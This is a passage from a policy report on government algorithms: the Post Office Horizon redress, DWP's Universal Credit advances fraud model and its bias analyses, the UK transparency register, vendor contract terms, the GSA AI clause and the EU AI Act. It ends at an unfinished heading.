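Redress has become quicker but is unfinished. In October 2025 the Post Office's chair put the total paid at over £1.2 billion, to 9,100 people (Railton, *We apologise unreservedly*). A year later the total was more than £1.7 billion and 87% of claims were settled (Lloyd, 2026, *Post Office scandal*). Wrongly prosecuted subpostmasters have until summer 2027 to apply. The government has also announced an investigation into software that some branches used before Horizon.

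Williams also asked the government to define "full and fair" redress as what a claimant would win in a civil court, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025). That standard is more generous than the first settlement, in 2019, when the 555 claimants received £57.75 million and most of it went on legal and funding costs.

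The public has paid this bill so far. Fujitsu (2025) apologised again when the first volume appeared and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. In June 2026 a committee of MPs urged the company to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. Fujitsu does not seem to have made one by late October. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* suggested that the final bill could exceed hundreds of millions of pounds once the inquiry has established Fujitsu's share of the blame. Castleton is already suing both Fujitsu and the Post Office for millions.

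The Post Office has found it hard to leave its supplier. On 30 June 2026, it postponed for the third time signing the contract for a replacement (Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026)). More than six years after the judgment, branches were still using Horizon, though in a later version.

### The risk model for Universal Credit advances

New claimants wait about five weeks for their first Universal Credit payment, but they can ask for an advance and repay it later. By the end of 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) suspected that fraudsters had obtained nearly 100,000 of these advances, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Before the pandemic a caseworker met every applicant. When those meetings stopped, fraud rose, and the department turned to a risk model.

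DWP's own documents indicate that the model is an in-house system, though individual contractors may have helped and some components may be commercial software. In its transparency record for the model, published in December 2025, DWP answered "No" to the question about third-party involvement and named its own Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the owner. DWP's data protection assessment, which is heavily redacted, lists no outside organisation as processing the data.

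The model has been in use since May 2022, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. An earlier audit put its first use in 2021–22 (UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*), perhaps because that audit counted a trial.

DWP trained the model on past requests that fraud investigators had classified as fraudulent or genuine. When a new request scores above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and a caseworker reviews it. The caseworker does not see the score or know that the model chose the case. DWP also sends caseworkers a random sample of low-scoring requests, so it can check the model without relying on complaints.

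DWP calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection. It compares the share of fraud among high-scoring requests with the share in a sample that combines high and low scores "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could not exceed two, so DWP presumably sampled the same fraction of each group or reweighted the results.

The savings have been small. In three years caseworkers rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved £4.4 million, or around £630 per request. DWP told auditors that it could not separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analysis. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the department did not clarify whether the savings had exceeded the cost.

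### The fairness analysis of February 2024

DWP had tested the model for fairness several times since at least July 2023, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. The best-known test is an 11-page analysis from February 2024. The department said in its annual accounts that the results raised no "immediate concerns", but it did not publish them. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained a redacted copy of the analysis under freedom of information rules later that year.

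The analysis measured how often the model referred people from each group to a caseworker and how those referrals turned out. It found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had not tested for differences by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the redactions hid from the public which age groups and nationalities fared worse, and whether disabled people were more or less likely to be wrongly selected.

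A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter, so the size of each disparity was important. jmason.ie's *UK benefits AI system found to show bias* (2024) highlighted DWP's statement that no established numerical benchmark existed for such disparities. Without a limit set beforehand, the department could decide after seeing the results that they were acceptable.

Its main defence was that a member of staff always makes the decision. This review gives applicants some protection. Computer Weekly asked whether caseworkers might trust the computer too much and got no answer, but caseworkers never see the score, so they can hardly defer to it. But as in Sweden, selection itself burdens applicants, because a referral delays the payment and may require them to find more evidence.

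Another defence is that a fraud model has to treat some claims differently from others. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". A model does have to distinguish between claims using facts that indicate fraud, but that doesn't help decide whether it checks a particular group more than the evidence justifies.

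### The analysis of July 2025

In January 2025, MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, asked DWP to share its results, "in confidence if necessary" (The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*). The department briefed them privately in June. In July it published *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a new analysis covering April 2024 to March 2025, with the figures it had previously withheld.

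DWP divided each group's rate by the rate for a comparison group. It called a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 "notable". The last column below is the product of DWP's two ratios, which gives the relative number of requests that caseworkers rejected after a referral.

| Group, and comparison group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct | Rejections per request |
|---|---|---|---|
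| Aged 16–24, against 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34, against 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54, against 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65, against 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over, against 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| People reporting an illness, against others | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

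The clearest problem concerned older people. Applicants aged 55–65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35–44, but their referrals were correct little more than half as often. People over 65 were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35–44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, because most people that age cannot claim Universal Credit. That ratio also limits how high the model's referral rate for the younger group could have been, a kind of figure DWP withholds elsewhere. Since no group's referral rate can exceed 100%, the rate for people aged 35–44 cannot have been above about 2%.

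DWP considered a result good if both ratios moved in the same direction. This is a poor test of its stated aim, which was to check each group at a rate consistent with the fraud found in it. Couples passed because the model referred them slightly less often and those referrals were less often correct. But caseworkers checked couples 83% as often as single people and found only a fifth as much fraud per request. Non-UK nationals failed, although the extra rejections were almost in proportion to the extra checks. Measured against DWP's aim, the model did much worse with couples than with non-UK nationals.

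Honest foreign applicants were still more than twice as likely as honest British ones to have a payment held up, which is the same conflict between definitions of fairness as in Sweden. DWP's figures may also rely on wrong labels, as the Dutch model did, because DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, even if the applicant was honest but could not produce the evidence in time.

DWP still could not test for most forms of discrimination because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions about matters such as ethnicity. It uses the answers only if at least 70% of a group has responded. Trendall quotes Amnesty International's evidence to MPs that the department might have created systems that were "untestable for discrimination".

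The department concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model while retraining it. Genuine requests that the model had flagged were delayed by a median of one day, the same as for other fraud checks. That is a modest harm for a typical applicant, but the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it leaves out anyone wrongly refused.

### Outside checks since 2025

In April 2026, nine months after DWP promised to retrain the model, Trendall still described the retraining as yet to happen, although the department had no supplier to wait for. On 10 July, DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published in September (DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026)).

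Freedom of information has worked slowly. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt, of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, requested the data protection assessments for DWP's risk models. The department refused, later released redacted copies, and then removed more redactions during a tribunal hearing in May 2024. The First-tier Tribunal took almost two more years to issue its decision, *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), partly because the judge was ill.

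The tribunal dismissed the appeal because it accepted that criminals could combine small details to defeat the department's controls. But it noted that neither of the two fraud cases DWP gave as examples involved inside knowledge of how the department processed data. It also criticised the assessments for confusing risks to claimants with risks to the department's computers. An English freedom of information release is open to everyone and cannot carry conditions, so the tribunal could not order the confidential access that the Spanish court had suggested for BOSCO.

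The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, visited DWP and examined classified information about the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the authority was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model, and that it closed the matter in August. That finding does not explain why foreigners were referred 2.27 times as often, because other facts can stand in for nationality, as Van der Linden showed with the Dutch example. The IMA may have had a good explanation for the difference, but it could not publish one.

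Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* found disparities in DWP's pilot models and examples of information the department once released but now withholds. It called for a halt to any model with unexplained disparities. Its description of the advances model as "riddled" with bias is stronger than the figures support. For instance, people who reported an illness were much less likely to be referred than others.

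### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

Since February 2024 the British government has required its departments to describe their algorithmic tools in a public register, using a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The requirement, which is set by government policy rather than legislation, also covers public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public.

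Uniandes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that the form has one tier with a short summary for the public and another with details for specialists. An agency must name the team and senior official responsible, explain how the tool fits into a decision, and describe human review and appeals. It must also describe the model, its data, performance and risks, and any impact assessments.

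The form is unusually useful for finding out who built a system. Agencies use it to report whether a third party was involved and, if so, the company's name, registration number and role, the type of procurement and the terms on which the company can use the data. These answers are clearer than the single American category of "vendor purchased", but they are self-reported, and a "No" doesn't show whether the agency hired individual contractors.

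By April 2026 the register had 125 entries, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025. DWP accounted for 12. The government had met its target for the end of 2025, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified by March 2025, so a tool that a department had overlooked would not count as missing. The target also left out the departments' associated public bodies.

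Auditors and MPs have mostly pressed for faster publication. In October 2025 the National Audit Office reported that DWP expected to comply by the end of the year. The entry for the advances model appeared on 16 December, more than three years after the model went live. The Public Accounts Committee has also made wider recommendations on government AI. In May 2026 the department responsible for them postponed most of its deadlines to the autumn or later, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

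Publication does not guarantee much information. DWP withheld 17 fields of the entry, saying that disclosure could help criminals. The withheld fields include the sources and quantity of training data, the model's design, and its name and version number. Without a version number, an outsider cannot tell whether the entry describes the model that the department tested in 2025 or a retrained replacement.

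The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows such omissions and lets agencies protect commercial interests, so an entry for a bought system could give the supplier's name and little else. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that nobody can formally challenge an omission from the register, whereas a person refused information under freedom of information law can complain and appeal. The form also has no field for known errors or past corrections, so an agency could complete it in full without mentioning a serious fault it had found.

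### Who held the evidence at each step

| Step | Horizon | Advances model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Subpostmasters, who saw the shortfall | DWP, from random checks and group statistics |
| Record | Fujitsu's error log and tickets | DWP's case outcomes and fairness analyses |
| Reproducing the fault | Fujitsu, which sold extracts of the data | DWP |
| Authority to stop | The Post Office, though it had no ready replacement | DWP |
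| Repair | Fujitsu | DWP |
| Redress | Courts, then government schemes | Ordinary appeals to DWP |

A subpostmaster knew something was wrong as soon as the cash did not match the figure on the screen. An applicant for an advance, like the Swedish parents, cannot tell that a model was responsible, and any unfairness is visible only in statistics that DWP alone can produce. In this respect, DWP controls the evidence more completely than Fujitsu did. If it had never run a fairness analysis, probably nobody outside the department would have known there was a problem.

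DWP looked for disparities without a lawsuit, checked some low-scoring cases at random, and eventually published figures that embarrassed it. The Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for a regular list of faults and the branches affected, and compared it with the people it was prosecuting, but this would have threatened convictions it had already won. DWP had less to fear from its results, since the worst of them meant delays and unnecessary requests for evidence. It might be less open about a fault that had sent people to prison.

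At the Post Office, too, the contract was only one obstacle. Post Office staff attended the 2010 meeting, and the organisation's own barrister warned it in 2013. If Horizon had been built in-house, the same people would still have decided what to disclose. But they would have found it harder to claim ignorance, because the error log would have been in the Post Office's own files, and prosecutors must give the defence relevant material that they hold. The Post Office would also have avoided paying for audit data case by case.

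DWP could have stopped using its advances model more easily than the Post Office could have stopped using Horizon. DWP could have switched the model off and sent more requests to caseworkers at random, though it would have missed some fraud. The Post Office could not run thousands of branches without accounting software, but without changing any code, it could have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft. Michigan could similarly switch off MiDAS's automatic fraud findings and keep the rest of the system.

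DWP is now testing another model, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Its mistakes could cost claimants more, because a review can lead to a demand for repayment. They could also be harder to trace. DWP's own staff decide entitlement, but the outsourcing company TP had about 2,600 people doing these reviews in January 2025. If the model keeps choosing the wrong claims, TP's staff may be the first to notice, and DWP will find out only if they record the problem and report it.

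## What contracts and law can require of a vendor

Whoever agreed that the Post Office would pay Fujitsu for extra extracts of Horizon's audit data probably did not expect people's liberty to depend on those extracts. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out things the parties will later care about, as software contracts nearly always do. An agency cannot foresee every situation or describe good work precisely enough for a court to enforce. A contract for a fraud-scoring product might require 99.9% uptime and 90% accuracy on a set of test cases but not specify how carefully the company must check the results for people in unusual households.

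### A model of cost-cutting

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997) analysed this problem in *The Proper Scope of Government*, with private prisons as their main example. In their model, whoever runs a public service can put effort into two things that the contract does not cover. Effort *e* goes into cutting costs, and effort *i* goes into improving quality. The benefit of the service to the public, B, and the cost of running it, C, are:

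B = B0 − b(e) + β(i)

C = C0 − c(e)

B0 and C0 are the benefit and cost of the basic service that the contract describes. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), while effort i on improving quality raises it by β(i). Both kinds of effort are measured in money, so one unit costs one dollar.

A contractor on a fixed fee keeps all the savings from cutting costs and bears none of the damage. It keeps cutting until another dollar of effort saves only one dollar, where c'(e) = 1. The public bears the damage, so the best stopping point for everyone together comes earlier, where the savings from another dollar of effort, minus the damage it does, equal one dollar, or c'(e) − b'(e) = 1.

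Suppose that savings are 24√e and the damage is equal to e, with all amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Who decides | Effort on cost-cutting | Savings | Damage to quality | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 144 | 288 | 144 | 0 |
| Best for everyone together | 36 | 144 | 36 | 72 |
| In-house staff | 16 | 96 | 16 | 64 |

The contractor spends $144,000 to save $288,000, so it makes a profit of $144,000 and does an equal amount of damage. If it had spent only $36,000, its profit would have fallen by just $36,000, to $108,000, and it would have done $108,000 less damage.

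In-house staff need the agency's approval to cut costs, and the agency takes quality into account. In the model, the staff and the agency bargain over the savings left after subtracting the damage to quality, and the staff get at most half. The staff therefore stop where c'(e) − b'(e) = 2. They cut too little, but in this example they come much closer to the best result than the contractor does.

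The model is less favourable to in-house work when it comes to improvements. A contractor with a good idea can bargain for more money to carry it out and gets half of its value. An employee gets half at best, and less if the agency could use the idea without them. Hart and his co-authors concluded that the case for in-house provision is strongest where cost-cutting does serious damage that a contract cannot prevent and where innovation matters less. Software that decides who gets benefits seems to fit the first condition, since a vendor can save a little money by testing fewer unusual cases, and a single mistake can leave a family without its income.

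The prediction for in-house staff holds only if the agency cares about the damage. Robodebt's managers had promised large savings, and the harm to recipients did not count against them. If managers get full credit for savings and ignore the damage, they will also continue until c'(e) = 1, which in the example means $144,000 of effort, the same as the contractor. The model is also about what a contract leaves out, but some of the worst requirements are written down. Michigan's request for proposals called for decisions "without staff intervention", and a more complete contract would only have enforced that more strictly.

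### The terms that matter most

An agency can reduce the problem by writing more of what it cares about into the contract, in a form that somebody can check. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) describes how to turn a principle into a requirement and then into a clause with an acceptance test. For a case-handling system, the principle of human control might become a requirement that staff can override every recommendation and that the system records both the recommendation and the final decision. Caseworkers would try this on realistic cases before the agency accepted delivery. The proposal is conceptual and has not yet been tested with real purchases.

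An audit clause is more useful if it specifically lets the agency submit test cases to the model in use, receive results broken down by group, and show the code to an independent expert under a confidentiality agreement. A general right to "audit the system" might get the agency only a meeting and a slide presentation. The contract should extend these specific rights to courts, auditors and regulators, and to experts acting for the people affected, such as the Houston teachers. It should also state who pays for the audits.

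Ownership matters more for data than for code. If the vendor owns the results or the records behind them, the agency may be unable to investigate an old decision after the contract ends. For code, it is usually enough for the agency to have a permanent licence to use and modify it, and to own whatever the vendor wrote specially for the agency. But an agency without the right or the skills to modify the software must still wait for the vendor to fix faults.

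A vendor can update a model without changing its name or price, so the contract also has to cover changes. It can require the vendor to notify the agency of changes, and it can give the agency a right of approval, which lets the agency keep the old version until it has tested the new one. For example, the agency could run 2,000 past cases through both versions and, if 60 results differed, ask caseworkers to read those 60 cases. Abbasi and colleagues also suggest guarantees of stable behaviour for the most important functions.

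Logs make it possible to investigate an individual complaint. They should record what went into the system, what came out, which version produced it and who made the final decision. The vendor also has to keep them long enough. If claimants have a year to appeal and the vendor deletes its logs after 90 days, the evidence will be gone before many appeals begin.

A vendor with fifty clients may learn of a fault from any of them, so its incident reports can give an agency information it could not collect on its own. A contract clause requiring these reports needs to define an incident and include faults found at other customers' sites, as Fujitsu's error log covered faults at other branches.

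Exit terms entitle an agency that leaves a vendor to a copy of its data in a usable format, documentation, help for the next supplier, and permission to keep running the old system during the switch. They also strengthen the agency's other rights, because a vendor has less reason to cooperate with a customer that cannot leave.

Vendors will charge for the extra work all these terms require, and some may not bid. An agency with nobody who can design test cases will get little out of the right to submit them.

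### What seven cities could get from their vendors

Johnson and colleagues interviewed the 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' contract templates and purchasing handbooks where they could get them. All seven cities had their own standard terms for buying technology, and three had already changed their purchasing practices for AI. Many employees had borrowed clauses from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. The coalition's model agreement requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, correct them, and let the government monitor and audit performance.

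Getting vendors to agree to such terms was harder. Employees described vendors who refused to provide the model or its training data, accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or a clear answer about whether they would train their models on the city's data. Many vendors cited intellectual property. After a city had signed, some vendors refused to let it opt out of new AI features or withheld data they had collected on residents and employees. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

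A city typically had to negotiate and sign the contract before it could use the system, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. A paid trial on the city's own cases before the main contract would avoid some of these regrets. Cities also acquire some systems without negotiating, so they have no chance to add clauses. A city that joins another government's existing contract, which officials call "piggybacking", often accepts that contract's terms unchanged, and an employee who signs up for a free chatbot accepts the vendor's standard terms of use.

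Whether a city could refuse a bad deal depended heavily on its internal rules. Rebecca (a pseudonym), a chief data officer, worked in a city where technical reviewers had to approve every AI purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she stopped the purchase. In other cities, reviewers could not block purchases, and some went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker. Office software that the whole administration uses is much harder to give up, and several employees could not switch off the AI features that vendors had added to it.

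Employees also disagreed about who should test a system after purchase. Seven thought it was the vendor's job, while four had evaluated systems themselves. One of the four worked in a department that had bought software to detect gunshots. The vendor didn't provide results or advice on how to measure them, so the staff created their own measures.

The interviews are good evidence that cities struggle to obtain these rights. However, they cover only the customers' side, and interviews with 19 people cannot show how often vendors refuse. Most of the new clauses were still being drafted or negotiated at the time, so the interviews offer little evidence of how useful the rights are once a city has them.

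### What vendors disclose about their own systems

The GovAI Coalition also has a form for vendors, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions about what a system does, how the vendor trained and tested it, and how it manages risks. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 for how much information they contained, using criteria from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten public employees.

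Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. They were much less forthcoming about training data: 22 got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one, and only 7 gave substantial information. One vendor answered that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed.

The answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one forms contained no results, although 18 of these mentioned a performance measure. Others gave a number without the information needed to interpret it, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". If nine in ten test questions were about opening hours and the rest were about appeals, a chatbot could score 90% while getting every appeals question wrong. None of the vendors reported a test on publicly available data, so buyers could not compare products.

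The interviews suggest several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, which vendors treated as a place to advertise. Vendors also worried that competitors would read anything they gave to a government, either in the register or through a freedom of information request. Some did not have the information because they had built their products on another company's foundation model, and that company had not told them what data it used.

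Confidential disclosure would address vendors' fear of competitors, but it would not help a vendor that doesn't know the answer. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments use the forms to start a conversation and then rely on audits, trials and their own tests. This seems right, but the study covers only voluntary forms, so it cannot show what vendors would disclose if a contract required it and penalized false answers. The scores also measure how much a vendor disclosed, and nobody checked whether it was true. Public agencies can disclose just as little about their own systems, as DWP's entry in the British register shows.

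### Correcting a model from the outside

If a vendor will not change its model, the customer can still adjust the model's output. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six published methods for doing this, using as its example an early warning system, which predicts which students are likely to drop out so that advisers can contact them. A public college in Ontario had bought a platform that built such a model automatically, and the college's staff could not alter the model.

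The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model either, so they trained a replica on 15 years of the college's records, which covered 168,550 new students. They treated the replica as closed, so the methods could use its predictions, the students' groups and the actual outcomes, and in one case other student records, but could not inspect or retrain it. They measured the results on 42,138 students left out of the training data.

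Before any adjustment, the replica predicted success for 92% of international students and 76% of domestic ones. Advisers contact only students who are predicted to fail, so the most harmful mistake is to predict success for a struggling student.

| Method | Students compared by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One new cut-off for everybody | Age, gender, residency | Small changes |
| Separate adjustment for each group | Age, gender, residency | 23 predictions changed for age, none for gender or residency |
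| Changing borderline predictions | Residency | Gap in predicted success grew from 16 to 21 points |
| Correcting predictions with a substitute model | Residency | Share of struggling international students missed rose from 56% to 77% |
| Reversing predictions that look biased | Gender | Share of struggling students missed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men |
| Equal rates of predicted success | Age, gender, residency | About half of all students flagged |

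The gender result explains the paper's title. The method was supposed to make successful women and successful men equally likely to get a correct prediction. It did, at 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men, by predicting success for nearly everyone. A college watching only that measure would see an improvement, even though most struggling students were no longer on the advisers' lists. Flagging half of all students has the opposite problem. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term.

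Two methods require someone to specify which group is disadvantaged. The researchers' versions assumed it was the smallest group, which widened the residency gap because the model already predicted success more often for international students, who were fewer. When the researchers instead chose the group with the lowest predicted success, one method changed nothing, and the other cut the gap to 8.6 points but also missed more struggling domestic students.

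McConvey and colleagues argue that a college with so little access could not detect or override such a mistake. This is too pessimistic, because they found the mistake by comparing predictions across groups, which the college could do without the vendor's help. Lack of access was a more serious obstacle for the method that used a substitute model. In its original form, this method submits the same person's data to the real model twice, changing only the group, and compares the predictions. The simulated contract did not allow such queries, but a clause giving the customer the right to submit test cases would allow them.

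The study covers only one college, and nobody could check how closely the replica's predictions matched those of the real system. It also did not compare its results with what retraining the model could have achieved. Full control of the model would have given the researchers more options, but they would still have faced the conflict between definitions of fairness, as the Swedish and British agencies that built their own models did.

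### The rules for US federal purchases

A city negotiating alone has little leverage, but the US federal government is a very large customer and can set terms for all its agencies. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It applies to purchases that agencies advertised from about the start of October 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. Contracts must permanently prohibit vendors from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also guard against lock-in, for example by asking for data and models that they can move to another supplier. They must be able to test and monitor what they have bought.

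The memo instructs agencies, so a vendor has to comply only if the agency puts the terms in its contract. A standard clause therefore makes a big difference. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, spent most of 2026 writing one. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that it came out amid the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of its model. After industry protested, GSA published a narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this version let contractors keep trade secrets out of the documentation they had to provide, and required the government to give them written notice and a chance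 to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a policy that the agency can use before it goes through formal rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describe its main terms:

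- The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, including the ones a user accepts by clicking.
- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate.
- The government can run its own automated tests and can suspend use of the model at any time.
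- If the government ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor pays decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

These terms would have solved some of the problems that city employees described. Under them, the government does not need the vendor's permission to test a model, and a click on a website cannot waive the government's rights. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) adds that the clause gives the buyer both notice of a model change and access to the successor, so that the buyer can run its own tests.

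The notice of harmful changes gives agencies limited protection, because the contractor decides whether a change is material and whether it has made the model worse, and an agency may use the worse model for a week before it hears. The contractor's liability for decommissioning is also capped, at $500,000 on a $2 million order, and removing a system that has become part of an agency's daily work could cost more than that.

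The clause also covers only large language models (the kind of AI that powers chatbots) and products in which such a model is an important feature. It would not normally cover a risk model like the ones in Rotterdam and Sweden, or a system of fixed rules like MiDAS. Agencies buying those systems have to write their own terms, following the OMB memo where it applies.

Industry's main complaint about the June version was that it made the wrong company responsible. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that GSA received more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for a model it does not control. It wanted GSA to withdraw the rule and disputed the agency's authority to make it. Nvidia objected that a developer that publishes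 a model for anyone to download could not comply, because it may never see government data or have any contact with the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, argued that its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make the developer disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased introduction and narrower government claims to data and intellectual property.

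These objections have some merit. Kuehnert and colleagues also found vendors that did not know how the model inside their product had been trained. But if the agency cannot hold the developer responsible, and the platform provider is not responsible either, the agency bears the risk while knowing less than both of them. The platform provider at least chooses which models to offer, and can test them or drop those whose developers refuse to answer questions.

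GSA gave the companies part of what they wanted. The final clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had proposed. The main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, but it need only use its "best efforts" to vet and oversee subcontractors. GSA also removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", which came from a 2025 executive order, and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective.

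Most people who reacted were relieved. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final version a significant improvement. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was uneasy about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that could mean very different things to different people. Her concern applies to specification control in general, because a clause that gives the government more power over what a model does will serve the public only as well as the officials who use it do.

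### Building and buying under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes some duties directly on the provider of an AI system and others on its deployer, so these duties apply even if an agency negotiated a weak contract. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A provider can be a public authority, and the system can be for its own use, so an agency that builds a system for itself is both provider and deployer.

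The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

| Duty for a high-risk system | Agency builds it | Agency buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation | Agency | Vendor |
| Assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Agency | Vendor |
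| Follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee it | Agency | Agency |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before using it | Agency | Agency |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | Agency | Each keeps the logs it controls |
| Deal with serious incidents | Agency reports to the regulator | Agency informs the vendor and the regulator; vendor also reports |
| Explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected | Agency | Agency |

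When an agency buys a system, the vendor takes on much of the technical work, but the agency must still assess how the system affects people's rights and explain its own decisions. To help it do so, the Act requires the vendor to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, limits and known risks. These instructions cover some of what the FactSheets left out, and the vendor is less free to treat them as advertising. Whether they help a caseworker explain a particular refusal depends on how specific they are.

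An agency can also become a provider without writing any code. If it commissions a custom system and puts it into service under its own name, it may be the provider. It also becomes one if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary product for a high-risk purpose. For example, if a city buys software to sort incoming letters by topic and then uses it to score benefit applications for eligibility, the city takes on a provider's duties for a system it may not fully understand. The original vendor generally has to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the product into a high-risk system.

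For most high-risk uses in public administration, the provider, whether a vendor or an agency that builds its own system, carries out the assessment itself, and no outside body checks it beforehand. Afterwards, regulators can demand documentation and training data from either. They can also obtain source code if they need it to assess the system and have exhausted other means, but they must keep it confidential. Trade secrets and copyright claims should not stop them.

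A company that neglects its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined at all. In a country that exempts them, a regulator would have a stronger financial threat against a vendor than against an agency that built the same system. Even where an agency can be fined, the fine comes out of public money, so it may not be much of a deterrent.

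Several of the most harmful systems in this comparison would probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, as Robodebt and MiDAS did. A risk model that learns from data is AI, but it is less clear whether choosing claims for a manual check counts as evaluating eligibility. A provider can also argue that a system is not high-risk because it performs only a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people, as fraud models generally do.

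The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its digital legislation. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launches a risk model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

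## Government tools built on rented AI models

An agency that counts as a provider under the EU AI Act may still rent the most complicated part of its system from a company. These hybrid systems are now easy to build because a large language model can do many different jobs without further training. Public employees may have written all the code and the prompts that instruct the model, but the answers come from a model that a company trained, usually runs and updates, and can withdraw.

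### One question to a tax chatbot

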